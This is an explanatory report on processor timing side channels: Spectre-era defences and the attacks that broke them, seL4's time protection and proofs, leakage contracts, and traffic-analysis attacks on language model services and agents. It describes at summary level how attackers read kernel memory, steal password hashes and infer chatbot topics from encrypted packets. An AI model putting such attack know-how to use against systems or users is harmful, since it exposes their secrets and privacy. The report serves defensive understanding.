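Processor makers also added controls over the predictor, and *ConTExT* lists three. IBRS stops less privileged code from influencing the predictions made for the kernel. STIBP stops one program from influencing the predictions made for another running on the same core, the part of a processor that executes instructions. IBPB is a barrier that stops earlier training from influencing later predictions, and an operating system can use it when switching between programs.

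These controls only help if software uses them. grsecurity's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* demonstrates an attack between ordinary programs and reports that almost none of them request IBPB, not even ones that handle passwords. Chrome was the only exception the researcher had seen. Intel's version of the barrier was also faulty, so until Intel updated its microcode, the attack would have worked even on a program that used it.

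Two programs running on one core at the same time can also spy on each other through the caches they share, and a barrier applied when the core switches programs comes too late to prevent this. Core scheduling, which Linux has offered since 2021, lets programs share a core only if they trust each other. Gligor's 1993 guide described a similar rule for programs with different levels of secrecy. If no trusted program is ready to run alongside the current one, half of the core's capacity stays idle. Linux's documentation says that core scheduling should generally perform at least as well as turning off core sharing altogether, though not always on a lightly loaded machine.

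### A chain of repairs

Each of these defences depends on an assumption about how the processor makes predictions. According to *SafeSpec*, the retpoline assumes that a return always uses the list of recent calls and that attackers can't tamper with this list. Neither assumption holds in general. A month later, *Spectre Returns!* described how to tamper with the list, although a retpoline overwrites the top entry just before using it. In 2022, the Retbleed attack exploited returns that ignored the list and used the ordinary predictor instead.

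Trujillo and Yan, in *TONTOU*, describe what followed on AMD processors. Linux adopted a defence called jmp2ret against Retbleed. The Inception attack defeated jmp2ret in 2023 by making the processor act on calls that weren't in the code, and AMD replaced it with saferet. Intel's defences went through a similar sequence. Its improved version of IBRS separated predictions for programs from those for the kernel, but attackers could still influence the kernel through the shared history of recent branches. Intel recommended clearing or isolating that history, but the Training Solo attack then trained the predictor from within the kernel.

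The repairs grew numerous, and some slowed processors considerably. Retbleed measured slowdowns of 14 percent for the AMD fix and 39 percent for the Intel one. According to Inception, using IBPB at every entry to the kernel would have stopped the attack but slowed some AMD processors by 93 to 217 percent.

### TONTOU

Trujillo and Yan, both at MIT, noticed that most of these defences share a weakness. The defences make the predictor safe at one moment and rely on it later, which works only if nothing hostile happens in between. TONTOU stands for "time of neutralization to time of use".

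On AMD's Zen 2 processors, saferet puts a safe address at the top of the list of recent calls, adjusts the program's memory and then executes the return. This leaves a gap of only two instructions. But Linux lets any program set a timer that interrupts the processor, even while the kernel is running. The researchers tried to time these interrupts to land in the gap, and between 5 and 12 percent did. Each interrupt made the kernel run its interrupt-handling code. The researchers had prepared the predictor so that this code would trigger Inception and replace the safe address with one of their own.

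They tested the attack on a machine running Linux 6.14 with its default protections. They first had to find the kernel, which Linux places at a random location in memory. This took about nine minutes and worked in all ten attempts. They could then read any kernel data at 5.47 bytes per second with 92 percent accuracy. An attempt to locate the file that holds the system's password hashes took 18 minutes on average and succeeded five times out of ten. Someone who steals the hashes still has to guess passwords and check them, but can do so on another computer.

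The evidence against Intel is weaker. According to The Hacker News (2026), Trujillo and Yan caused wrong predictions in the kernel on two Intel processors, in 0.22 percent of attempts on one and 0.037 percent on the other. They did not extract any secrets, which would also require a suitable disclosure gadget in the kernel. They think one is available because earlier researchers have found such gadgets.

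AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors as affected but attributes the problem to the way Linux implements saferet. Two AMD engineers had already fixed the problem in the kernel. After an interrupt in the gap, Linux now behaves as if the saferet sequence had finished and avoids executing another return. AMD's bulletin doesn't mention the fix, and The Hacker News pointed out that administrators can't easily check whether they have it.

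Intel's security announcement *TONTOU* (2026) relates the behaviour to earlier attacks and says the company plans no further guidance. Intel adds that it has not seen a complete attack on its processors outside the laboratory. Trujillo and Yan object that the existing guidance never mentions interrupts and that Linux's default settings don't stop the technique. Arm told The Hacker News that its existing guidance was sufficient and that attackers would not have direct control over its processors' predictions.

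Intel's decision is defensible as long as nobody demonstrates a full attack, but a later fix may be difficult. The obvious remedy is to clean the predictor again after every interrupt. This should work on AMD, but on Intel, as MIT News explains, it could make the attack more reliable, because the attacker needs the predictor in the same state each time and cleaning it would ensure that. Newer Intel chips have an instruction that should help. Blocking interrupts during the gap isn't practical on Intel, where the gap can last for much of the kernel's work.

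### Branch Target Reuse

Another 2026 attack exploits predictions that remain in the processor after the code they were made for is gone. Browsers and many other programs contain a just-in-time compiler, which turns a script into machine instructions while the script runs. When the script finishes, the compiler can reuse the memory that held those instructions for another script. *Branch Target Reuse* (2026), from the VUSec security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, shows that the processor may still hold predictions pointing to where the old code began.

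The attacker runs one script to train the predictor, deletes it and gets the compiler to put a second script in the same memory. The processor then speculatively jumps to the old starting point, which may now be in the middle of the new script. It can land just past a safety check, or inside a number whose bytes it then treats as instructions.

Ordinary Linux users can install small filter programs that restrict what their own software may do, and the kernel translates these filters with a just-in-time compiler. VUSec used this compiler to read kernel memory at 8 bytes per second on recent Intel processors, despite the enabled protections. The team also bypassed an optional defence that disguises numbers in the filters. In its demonstration, the attack followed the kernel's records from one running program to the next until it found the one holding the administrator's password hash. According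 to a comment on Red Hat's *Bug 2507218 (CVE-2026-64507)* (2026), the attack takes minutes.

VUSec did not build complete attacks on the other two compilers it examined. In Firefox, it estimated that an attack could leak tens of bytes per second. Other tabs may be exposed because Firefox has not fully deployed site isolation. In GraalVM, an Oracle system that runs several programming languages, the attack bypassed the masks that protect memory against Spectre, but GraalVM's background work erased the old predictions before the team could use them to steal data.

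Chip makers told VUSec that software should deal with the problem, since IBPB already exists. Oracle and the Linux developers then addressed it in software. Linux now uses IBPB before it reuses a filter's memory. The kernel skips this step if a retpoline already protects the jump, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-64507* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws. By late July, Gupta had announced versions of the fix for older kernels in *Backports available* (2026), about two months before VUSec published its exploit.

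### RISC-V and AMD Turin

RISC-V is an open design that any company can use to build processors. Many people thought that the RISC-V chips on sale were too simple to be vulnerable to Spectre, so programmers had done little to protect them. *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026) tested every commercial model that runs instructions out of order, from SiFive and T-Head, and found that Spectre worked on all of them.

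The attack read kernel memory at 338 bytes per second on T-Head's Xuantie C910, according to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026). That is about 60 times as fast as TONTOU, mainly because there was hardly any protection to get past. RISC-V has no instruction specifically for stopping speculation, so the researchers had to test which existing instructions stopped it on each chip. Linux has accepted several of their patches, and SC Media says both manufacturers are working on the problem.

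AMD's Turin server processors also lacked protection. In July 2025, AMD disclosed flaws in earlier models that it called transient scheduler attacks. On those models, a read can briefly appear to finish with the wrong data, and that data affects how long other instructions take. AMD had said its Zen 5 processors, which include Turin, were not vulnerable to two of these flaws. It has now reversed that assessment and disclosed a third flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). Operators who relied on the earlier statement had no reason to turn on the defences.

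Google has protected its cloud customers from one another. Each customer must still install an operating system patch to protect the programs on their own virtual machine from each other. They must then stop and start the machine, because a reboot is not enough. As of mid-November, Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had fixed the new flaw only in its development branch. Neither AMD nor Google reported any attacks.

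### Patching and redesign

Some evidence supports continued patching. Billions of vulnerable processors are in use and can't be replaced quickly. Each repair also makes the next attack harder. In the original example, the attacker only had to make the processor mispredict a single check, whereas TONTOU has to hit a gap of six bytes. Some repairs slow processors only slightly. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich presented VMScape, an attack that let a customer's virtual machine steal disk encryption keys from the software running it. According to the abstract quoted by Semiconductor Engineering (2025), clearing the predictor at selected moments prevents this with minimal loss of speed in common situations.

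The attacks are also slow, but that is less reassuring. The table shows how long each would take to read a 256-bit key whose location the attacker already knows, and to copy 16 gigabytes of memory.

| Attack | Rate in bits per second | 256-bit key | 16 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TONTOU, AMD Zen 2 | 44 | 6 seconds | 100 years |
| Branch Target Reuse, Intel | 64 | 4 seconds | 68 years |
| VMScape, AMD Zen 4 | 256 | 1 second | 17 years |
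| Spectre on RISC-V, Xuantie C910 | 2,704 | 0.1 seconds | 1.6 years |

Nobody could use these attacks to copy a whole machine, but the demonstrations show that attackers can find passwords and keys without reading everything else. All four rates are far above the Orange Book's acceptable limit of 1 bit per second.

Advocates of a redesign can point to the long series of repairs. Trujillo and Yan argue that some gap between cleaning the predictor and using it is unavoidable, because the two happen at separate times. A patch can protect one gap, but it leaves the next defence with the same weakness. Software defences also depend on one another. *Triosecuris* (2026) shows that an attacker who can misdirect an indirect branch can bypass even a strong form of speculative load hardening by sending execution past the instruction that detects a wrong path. The paper proposes a combined defence with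 a formal proof, but the proof applies to a real processor only to the extent that its model describes that processor accurately.

Researchers have proposed changes to the hardware since 2018. *SafeSpec* would keep the effects of speculation in temporary storage and move them into the cache only once the prediction is confirmed. *ConTExT* would let programmers mark secrets in memory so that the processor does not use them while speculating. The paper criticised other proposals for requiring large hardware changes or considering only leaks through the cache. The second criticism proved important in 2021, when a team showed that speculative instructions could delay earlier, legitimate ones by competing with them for parts of the processor. These delays leaked secrets even from designs that hid all changes to the cache.

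A redesign would therefore have to control everything that speculation can influence, and manufacturers would have to say exactly what they guarantee. At present they leave much of the work to others. Chip makers told VUSec to look to software for mitigations, and AMD attributed TONTOU to Linux. When ETH Zurich researchers attacked another part of AMD's processors, AMD's *Microarchitectural Attacks on the Stack Engine* (2025) simply repeated the company's advice to write constant-time code. Developers can reasonably follow that advice for a cryptographic library, but hardly for a whole operating system. There is no real alternative to patching machines already in use, but eight years of broken repairs are a strong reason to change the design of new processors, even if that makes them somewhat slower.

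## Attempts to remove timing leaks completely, and what stops them

Most repairs to existing processors close one known leak at a time, but a research group at the University of New South Wales in Sydney aims to build an operating system that closes every path by which one program's use of the processor can affect another program's timing. The group works on seL4, a small kernel for security-critical systems. Earlier proofs had established that seL4 blocks storage channels through any memory or registers it keeps track of, but Heiser and Klein pointed out in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) that those proofs did not account for time.

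Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, proposed that the kernel prevent timing leaks between groups of programs, called domains. Some hardware keeps traces of what a program did, and these can affect later timing. To stop domains from sharing these traces, the kernel either gives each domain its own part of the hardware or has the domains take turns and wipes the hardware between turns.

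The group tests this against the worst case, a Trojan horse in one domain that deliberately signals to a spy program in another. If the two can't communicate through a piece of hardware, a non-malicious program won't leak through it by accident.

### Colouring, clearing and padding

The kernel can divide the larger caches by choosing which memory each domain gets. A page's address determines where in the cache its data can go, so pages with suitably different addresses never compete for space. Pages that can compete have the same "colour". The number of colours is

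S / (w × P)

where S is the size of the cache, w is the number of blocks it can hold at each position, and P is the size of a page. On the Intel processor that Ge and colleagues tested, the second-level cache holds 256 kilobytes, with eight blocks at each position and pages of 4 kilobytes. That gives eight colours, so two domains can have four each. The smallest data cache holds only 32 kilobytes, which gives one colour, and the kernel can't divide it.

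The kernel therefore has to clear the small caches, the branch predictors and the table that speeds up address translation at every switch between domains. But the time this takes also leaks information. Before clearing a cache, the processor has to copy any modified data back to memory, so a Trojan horse can lengthen the switch by modifying more data. On an Arm processor this channel carried 1.4 bits per switch. To close it, the kernel always waits until a fixed time after the switch began, 58.8 microseconds on the Intel machine and 62.5 on the Arm one.

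The domains also share the kernel. In one test, the Trojan horse signalled by choosing which system call to make, and the spy detected which parts of the cache the kernel's code had used. This leaked 395 bits per second even though the programs' own memory was fully coloured. Ge and colleagues gave each domain its own copy of the kernel, which made the leak negligible. They also had the kernel block interrupts belonging to other domains, because a Trojan horse could otherwise set a timer to go off during the spy's turn.

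### Channel capacities before and after

Random noise can make a closed channel appear to carry information. To allow for this, Ge and colleagues shuffled their measurements, which destroys any real connection between signal and timing. They then calculated how much apparent leakage chance alone would produce, and counted a channel as open if the leakage in the unshuffled measurements exceeded that limit. The table gives the results in thousandths of a bit per attempt, with the chance limit in brackets.

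| Hardware | Intel, before | Intel, after | Arm, before | Arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| First-level instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| Address translation table | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch target predictor | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history predictor | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
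| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

Every Arm result is within its limit, but the test's sensitivity varied. For the branch target predictor, the limit after protection is nearly ten times the leak measured before protection, so the test could have missed the original leak.

On Intel, the instruction cache still leaked a negligible amount, but the second-level cache leaked 50.5 thousandths of a bit per attempt. If each attempt takes 2 milliseconds, as in the kernel test, that is about 25 bits per second, well above the Orange Book's acceptable rate of 1 bit per second. Ge and colleagues suspected that the prefetcher was the cause. Turning it off reduced the leak to 6.4 thousandths of a bit, still above the chance limit of 4.1 thousandths. Clearing every cache and turning off the prefetcher closed the channel, but each switch then took 271 microseconds instead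 of 30. Intel had no instruction for clearing only the first-level caches, so the kernel had to fill them with its own data, which might not push everything else out.

Time protection had little effect on speed. When programs took turns of 10 milliseconds and each had half the cache, two test programs ran 5.5 and 0.1 percent slower on Intel. On Arm, one ran 0.3 percent slower, and another ran 2 percent faster because the program it took turns with could no longer push its data out of the cache.

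The design does not cover some channels. Programs on different cores can signal to each other by competing for access to memory, and Ge and colleagues thought this was probably impossible to prevent on current hardware. Their defence against a Trojan horse that uses this channel therefore assumes that only one domain runs at a time. The kernel also cannot help a program that leaks information through its own running time.

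### An instruction that clears timing state

On RISC-V, the group could change the hardware as well. In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022), Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues added an instruction called fence.t to CVA6, a fairly simple open-source processor. Without protection, CVA6's data cache leaked about 1.6 bits per attempt, enough to transmit a 256-bit key in a third of a second. Using only the existing instructions, the kernel could reduce this to about 1.2 bits.

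Researchers first made the fence.t instruction clear the components that attackers were known to use. A small leak remained, partly because the cache chose which data to replace using a pseudo-random number generator whose state depended on what the previous program had done. They then searched for hidden components like this generator and cleared those too, but a leak of about a quarter of a bit sometimes appeared. The clearing signal reached some parts of the processor before others, so a part that still held information could pass it to one that was already clean.

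Their third version instead resets everything in the core except the state that programs need to keep, such as the contents of their registers. They concluded that this closed every channel they tested. One of the ten results was slightly above its chance limit (13.5 against 13.4), but results will sometimes exceed a 95 percent limit even without a leak. The full reset took no longer than clearing selected components, because copying modified data back to memory takes most of the time. With a thousand switches per second on a 1 GHz processor, the overhead is about 2 percent.

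At least inside one core, this largely removes the need to identify every channel, which Lampson doubted anyone could do. The designers instead need a list of what to keep, and the instruction set already defines most of it. If they leave something off that list, programs will probably crash and somebody will notice, whereas an overlooked leak causes no visible failure. They still have to find any memory blocks that a reset doesn't clear and wipe those separately.

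Faster processors make it harder to separate what to keep from what to clear. Many move a program's registers around internally and use a table to record where each one is. The table affects timing, so the kernel has to clear it, but clearing it would lose the program's data. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) solved this by having the kernel save the registers to memory first and restore them afterwards. The work used an open-source version of T-Head's C910, a design on which Spectre later proved very effective. The method needed only one new instruction, and programs ran 1 percent slower on average. The leaks disappeared in all three components for which the paper showed results.

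No manufacturer has to provide such an instruction yet. RISC-V International's *2025-02-11 Ordinary Meeting Notes* (2025) record a discussion of a draft standard, and in January 2026 the organisation was looking for a chair and vice-chair for the group responsible (RISC-V International, 2026). *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that an experimental RISC-V platform called Cheshire now has all the features the research group had found missing elsewhere. It has fence.t, padding in hardware, and a large cache that the kernel can divide into parts of different sizes and clear one at a time.

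### The unfinished proof

A proof could rule out leaks that these measurements missed, but it has to work even though nobody outside the manufacturer knows exactly what a processor does. For example, the order in which a processor reads memory depends on undocumented details.

In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) used a model that tracks the set of every address the kernel might touch, so they did not need to know the exact sequence of accesses. They proved that, for every possible sequence within that set, no secret from one domain reaches any timing state that another can observe. The result holds if the kernel touches only addresses in the current domain's part of memory and carries out each switch correctly, and if the hardware clears, divides and waits as required.

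The work also exposed a mistake in the original design. The kernels shared a little data, and Ge and colleagues had tried to put it into a known state by reading all of it into the cache at each switch. Buckley and colleagues concluded that ordinary reads cannot guarantee this unless one knows how the cache chooses what to replace. They now think the kernel can shrink the shared data to a tiny amount and always read it in the same order, so that the reads would reveal nothing.

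The group still has to prove that seL4 meets the theorem's conditions. Many of seL4's existing proofs assume that reading memory changes nothing, but in the new model every read adds to the set of touched addresses. In the September 2026 talk *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison counted more than 685 proofs still broken after the first round of repairs. According to the talk's abstract (seL4 Summit, 2026), a new approach has removed the main cause of the breakages, but the verification is ongoing.

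Other parts are unfinished too. Padding works only if the kernel waits at least as long as the slowest possible switch, and in July 2026 Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues were still working out the reliable instruction times needed to calculate that wait (*Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*). The company PlanV is verifying the hardware for fence.t, according to Trustworthy Systems' project page, *Time Protection*.

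Even when complete, the proof will cover only a single core running domains that never communicate. Communication is hard to add, even when domain A may send messages to B but B must not send anything back. Delivering a message means writing to B's memory, which takes longer if the data isn't in B's part of the cache, so A can learn something about B by timing the delivery. The group has a prototype that addresses this, but plans to verify it later.

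### Hardware-software contracts

Time protection stops programs from affecting each other's timing, but a program that handles secrets and responds to untrusted users also needs to control its own timing. To do this, its programmer has to know what information the processor reveals, which a hardware-software contract specifies precisely. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) presents a framework for writing contracts that cover speculative execution.

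Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, gives the example of a processor that takes one cycle to divide by 0 or 1 and 32 cycles to divide by anything else. Under a suitable contract, every division may reveal its divisor, and nothing else leaks.

The programmer then proves that changing the secret never changes the list of divisors. The hardware designer proves that any two runs with the same list look the same to the attacker if the processor starts in the same state. Together, these proofs show that changing the secret changes nothing the attacker can see. A program that divides a secret by 7 passes because the divisor is always 7, but one that divides 7 by a secret fails because the divisor depends on the secret. The programmer doesn't need to know how the divider works, and the designer can change it as long as the contract still holds.

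A contract doesn't make every program safe. If a program waits one second when the secret has one value and a hundred seconds when it has another, no practical processor will hide the difference.

The hardware half is harder to prove. Reineke writes that existing methods work on fairly simple open-source processors but not on complex commercial ones. *Granite* (2026) describes a modular method intended to keep the number of processor states manageable. Commercial chips have secret designs, so researchers can only test them. A tool called Revizor generates programs and pairs of inputs that should look identical under a contract, runs them on the chip and checks for differences. Researchers later used this approach to find previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors.

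The timing modes that Arm and Intel already offer are close to contracts, but they don't rule out timing variations caused by speculation. Reineke considers it an open question how to express exactly what these modes guarantee.

### Why no checker is perfect

No tool can correctly decide for every program whether it leaks. Given any program Q that doesn't use the secret, one can write a new program that runs Q and then, if Q finishes, waits one second or two depending on a bit of the secret. The new program leaks if and only if Q finishes. A perfect leak checker could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a tool could try every state, but there are far too many.

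A tool can still be sound, meaning that it never approves a program that leaks, but it will then reject some safe programs. Suppose a program on Reineke's processor divides by `secret | 2`, which forces the second-lowest bit to 1. The divisor can never be 0 or 1, so the division always takes 32 cycles and nothing leaks. But the divisor still depends on the secret, so a tool using the contract above rejects the program. A more precise contract, under which a division reveals only whether its divisor is 0 or 1, would allow it.

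Reineke describes two much stricter methods, which find instructions that are safe to use with any secret operand. Branches and memory accesses never qualify, so a program restricted to the approved instructions couldn't branch or access memory, even when only public data is involved.

This is a minor problem for someone writing new code, who can rewrite whatever the tool rejects. It matters more for an operator who has to run millions of lines of other people's software.

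### Safe specifications, leaky implementations

Even a correct proof about a design may not apply to the finished system. Engineers usually prove that an implementation refines its specification, meaning that it does only what the specification allows. Buckley and colleagues give the example of a random number generator whose specification allows it to return any integer. An implementation that always returns a secret key satisfies this specification, since the key is an integer.

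In the refinement paradox, a specification can look secure because it leaves a choice open, but the implementation can then use the secret to make that choice. C creates a similar problem because it defines what a program must compute but not how long it should take, so compilers can turn masks back into branches.

One way around the paradox is to specify everything an observer can see, leaving no choice open, as the older seL4 proofs did. This approach doesn't work for timing, because the specification would have to describe the processor's undocumented behaviour. The newer proof leaves the order of memory accesses open, so it also has to show that every permitted order is safe. It does so on the condition that the choice of order doesn't depend on another domain's secrets.

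### What manufacturers gain from saying nothing about time

Instruction sets mostly define the results of instructions and leave out their timing. NSF (2019), the report of a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation, traces this practice to the IBM 360, which gave programmers a published definition of what the hardware would do. Engineers could then make the hardware faster without breaking existing programs. A specification that also covered timing would limit that freedom. The workshop judged side and covert channels to be "expensive to remove and impractical to close completely".

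The conflict is greatest for optimisations that depend on the data. In the division example, the processor saves 31 cycles when the divisor is 0 or 1. To hide whether the divisor was 0 or 1, it would have to wait those 31 cycles anyway, losing the saving.

*Opening Pandora's Box* (Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, 2021) examined what optimisations proposed by computer architects would reveal. One is the silent store, in which the processor skips a write if the value is already in memory at that location. An attacker who can choose the old value and tell whether the write took place can therefore test guesses about the new one. Constant-time code doesn't prevent this, because the processor can skip a write even when the code always issues it. The paper also warned about prefetchers that treat data as addresses, three years before the GoFetch attack used one to steal keys.

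A fast processor doesn't have to leak secrets. Its optimisations can safely depend on public data, and it can switch them off for secret data, as Arm's timing mode does for some instructions. But software has to indicate which data is secret, and most software doesn't.

### The price of not sharing

Cloud companies make money by keeping their machines busy, and Ge and colleagues accepted that this rules out giving each customer a separate processor.

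Dividing one machine is cheaper but still wastes some of its capacity. On Arm, most test programs slowed by less than 1 percent when they had half the cache, but one that used a lot of memory slowed by 6.5 percent. Colours are all the same size, so a domain may get more or less than it needs. The version of seL4 that Buckley and colleagues used also gives each domain a fixed turn, so any time a domain doesn't use is wasted, as it would have been on Multics.

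### Why partitioned machines have an easier time

Supporters of time protection can reply that these obstacles mostly affect machines that must run any user's programs. Turing's result concerns arbitrary programs, but seL4 is a single program. The proof does not require analysing the software inside the domains, because it assumes the worst about all of it. Data-dependent optimisations can stay, since the kernel erases their traces before the next domain runs. The controller in a vehicle or factory may run the same few programs for years, so its designers can work out in advance how much time and cache each one needs. Heiser and Klein claimed in 2019 that they would be able to prove time protection on any hardware that met their requirements.

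That seems right for isolated domains on a single core, and the physical leaks that a chip can't avoid usually matter less when the attacker can only run software. But in most useful systems, some programs communicate, and most processors now have several cores. In a cloud, a Trojan horse can send its data over the internet, so Ge and colleagues aimed only to stop accidental leaks there. Sison concludes that an operating system can isolate timing if the hardware supports it, but most hardware doesn't yet.

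### Language models that look for leaks

People who can't partition a system usually have to list its leaks and close them one by one. That now looks harder, because language models can find more leaks quickly.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, built a system called SCAgent and tested it on iPhones. They assumed the attacker had persuaded someone to install a harmless-looking app, such as an audio player, that asks for no special permissions. The app can't see what other apps are doing, but iOS lets it read general figures about memory, storage and network use.

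SCAgent uses a language model to read the system's documentation and propose measurements that might reveal a user's activity. Because models sometimes invent features, SCAgent checks that each proposal matches the documentation, that an ordinary app could carry it out, and that the results differ between activities. It reports failures to the model, which tries again. Another part of SCAgent explores Android versions of popular apps to find activities worth spying on, such as planning a trip or tracking health, and the researchers then test those activities on iPhones.

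SCAgent found 39 measurements that no earlier study had reported, spread over 24 system interfaces. By combining measurements, it identified which of 100 apps was on the screen with 98.1 percent accuracy and which of 100 websites someone was visiting with 96.7 percent. Without the channels known from earlier work on iOS, accuracy was still 95.0 percent for apps and 90.1 percent for websites, so the attack would have worked almost as well if Apple had blocked all of those channels.

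The main tests used iOS 15.3 and 16.3. On the much newer iOS 26.4.2, SCAgent still identified websites with 96.5 percent accuracy and apps with 82.0 percent, although the app test was much smaller. Xu and colleagues reported the leaks to Apple in January 2026, and Apple was still examining them when they wrote the paper.

Defenders can and should use the same tools before they release a system, but the tools won't give them a complete list of channels. A search that finds 39 new leaks doesn't show how many it missed, and SCAgent relies on documentation, which leaves out much of what happens inside a processor. Automated discovery also weakens the argument that a leak can be left open because only a rare expert could find it. It strengthens the case for designs like the full reset in fence.t, which erase everything except what someone has specifically decided to keep.

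## Encrypted traffic and shared caches in language model services

The main side channels in language model services come from features that make the services fast. A service sends its answer in pieces as the model writes it, so someone watching the connection can see the sizes and timing of the packets even though encryption hides the text. The service may also save the work it did on one customer's prompt and reuse it for another's, so a customer can learn what others have sent by timing how soon a reply starts.

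### What encryption leaves visible

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. Chatbots usually send each token, or a small group of them, as soon as it is ready. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the text but not its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relationship as

size of encrypted data = size of text + C

where C is a small constant. If C is 100 bytes, packets of 104, 105, 103, 101 and 106 bytes carry tokens of 4, 5, 3, 1 and 6 characters. The operator of a Wi-Fi network, an internet provider or a government can all read these sizes without breaking the encryption.

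In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky used token lengths to reconstruct chatbots' answers. Many sentences have the same sequence of lengths. For example, "They found her a doctor" and "They found him a lawyer" match if each word is one token and spaces don't count. The attack therefore used a second language model, trained to produce plausible text for a given sequence of lengths. Cloudflare, which runs AI services, responded by adding a string of random length to each piece of an answer.

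Sending several tokens together also hides their individual lengths. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already did this, though McDonald and Bar Or think the purpose was probably to send fewer messages.

### Recognising a topic

McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tried to identify the topic of a conversation without reconstructing any of it. Their target topic was whether money laundering is legal. They sent 100 versions of the question, 100 times each, to 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the reply packets, keeping 20 versions for testing.

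They scored the classifiers by combining two measures. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that really are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100 percent and guessing scores about 50. For 12 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98 percent, and for 17 it scored above 97. (The paper's text says 17 scored above 98, but its own table doesn't support this.)

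Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing. Against Mistral Large, an attack using sizes alone scored 100 percent, while one using times alone scored 64 percent. The leak also depends on how a company serves the model. Attacks on GPT-4o mini scored 98.6 percent through OpenAI but 93.4 percent through Microsoft's Azure.

### One conversation in ten thousand

An observer looking for a rare topic has to search through many ordinary conversations. Suppose a classifier detects half the conversations about money laundering and wrongly flags one in a thousand others. For every 10,000 ordinary conversations and one about money laundering, it raises ten false alarms and has a 50 percent chance of detecting the one about money laundering, so fewer than 5 percent of its alarms are correct.

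McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to this ratio of 10,000 to one. For 17 models, they report 100 percent precision when the classifier catches 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations. For eight of those models, precision stays at 100 percent when the classifier catches half.

These figures are less reliable than they sound because the test was small. A precision of 100 percent means that the classifier raised no false alarms in the test, and the published percentages fit a test set of about 2,340 ordinary questions, a fifth of the total. A single false alarm among 2,340 is equivalent to about 4.3 in 10,000, which would cut precision at 50 percent recall to 10.5 percent, exactly the figure the paper gives for four of the other nine models. Even with no false alarms in the test, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 13 in 10,000. At 20 percent recall, only about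 1.5 percent of alarms would then be correct. The results are therefore consistent with either an excellent surveillance tool or one whose alarms are nearly always wrong. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the research, acknowledges that the precision figures are projections limited by the amount and variety of data.

Observers can improve their odds, though. McDonald and Bar Or found that accuracy kept rising with more training data on the one model where they tested this. Someone who returns to a topic also gives the classifier several chances to detect it. If errors were independent, a classifier that wrongly flags one conversation in a thousand would wrongly flag both of two conversations only once in a million. An observer who already suspects a particular person also doesn't have to search through thousands of strangers.

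### Timing leaks from guessing ahead

Packet timing can also depend on the text. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a fast method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all at once. Correct guesses go out together, so predictable passages arrive faster.

Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reproduces the abstracts of two papers on this leak. In one, Carlini and Nasr identified the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or coding, with over 90 percent precision on open-source systems. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could tell certain messages apart or infer the user's language. An active attacker could recover phone numbers or credit card numbers from the open-source systems.

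The other paper, *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, tested how accurately an attacker could identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent. Accuracy ranged from 77.6 to 100 percent across four methods of speculative decoding, compared with 2 percent for guessing. When the researchers made the model's answers more varied, accuracy ranged from 24 to 99.6 percent.

### Traffic from agents

An agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, produces more distinctive traffic than a chatbot. For example, an agent that makes images sends a short description, then nothing while it generates the image, and then a large burst of data.

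Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, built a system called AgentPrint that recognises such patterns. It identified which of 50 agents someone was using with 86.7 percent accuracy, and did only slightly worse when the traffic included agents it had never seen. (The websites and tool providers that an agent contacts can learn other things from its actions.)

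Zhang and colleagues then used people's choice of agents to infer their occupations, which they grouped into 12 categories. For simulated users in jobs with high exposure to language models, the right category was among AgentPrint's top three guesses 73.9 percent of the time. Across all jobs, this fell to 58.9 percent, compared with 25 percent for three random guesses. For 49 real people, the figure was 69.1 percent, based on the agents they preferred.

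*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) reports a larger benchmark of 60,000 recorded exchanges with ten open models. A classifier identified the model from the traffic with 95.7 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It also identified which of six kinds of prompt the user had sent, such as coding or summarising, from the reply traffic alone. Its accuracy on that task was 67.4 percent, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing.

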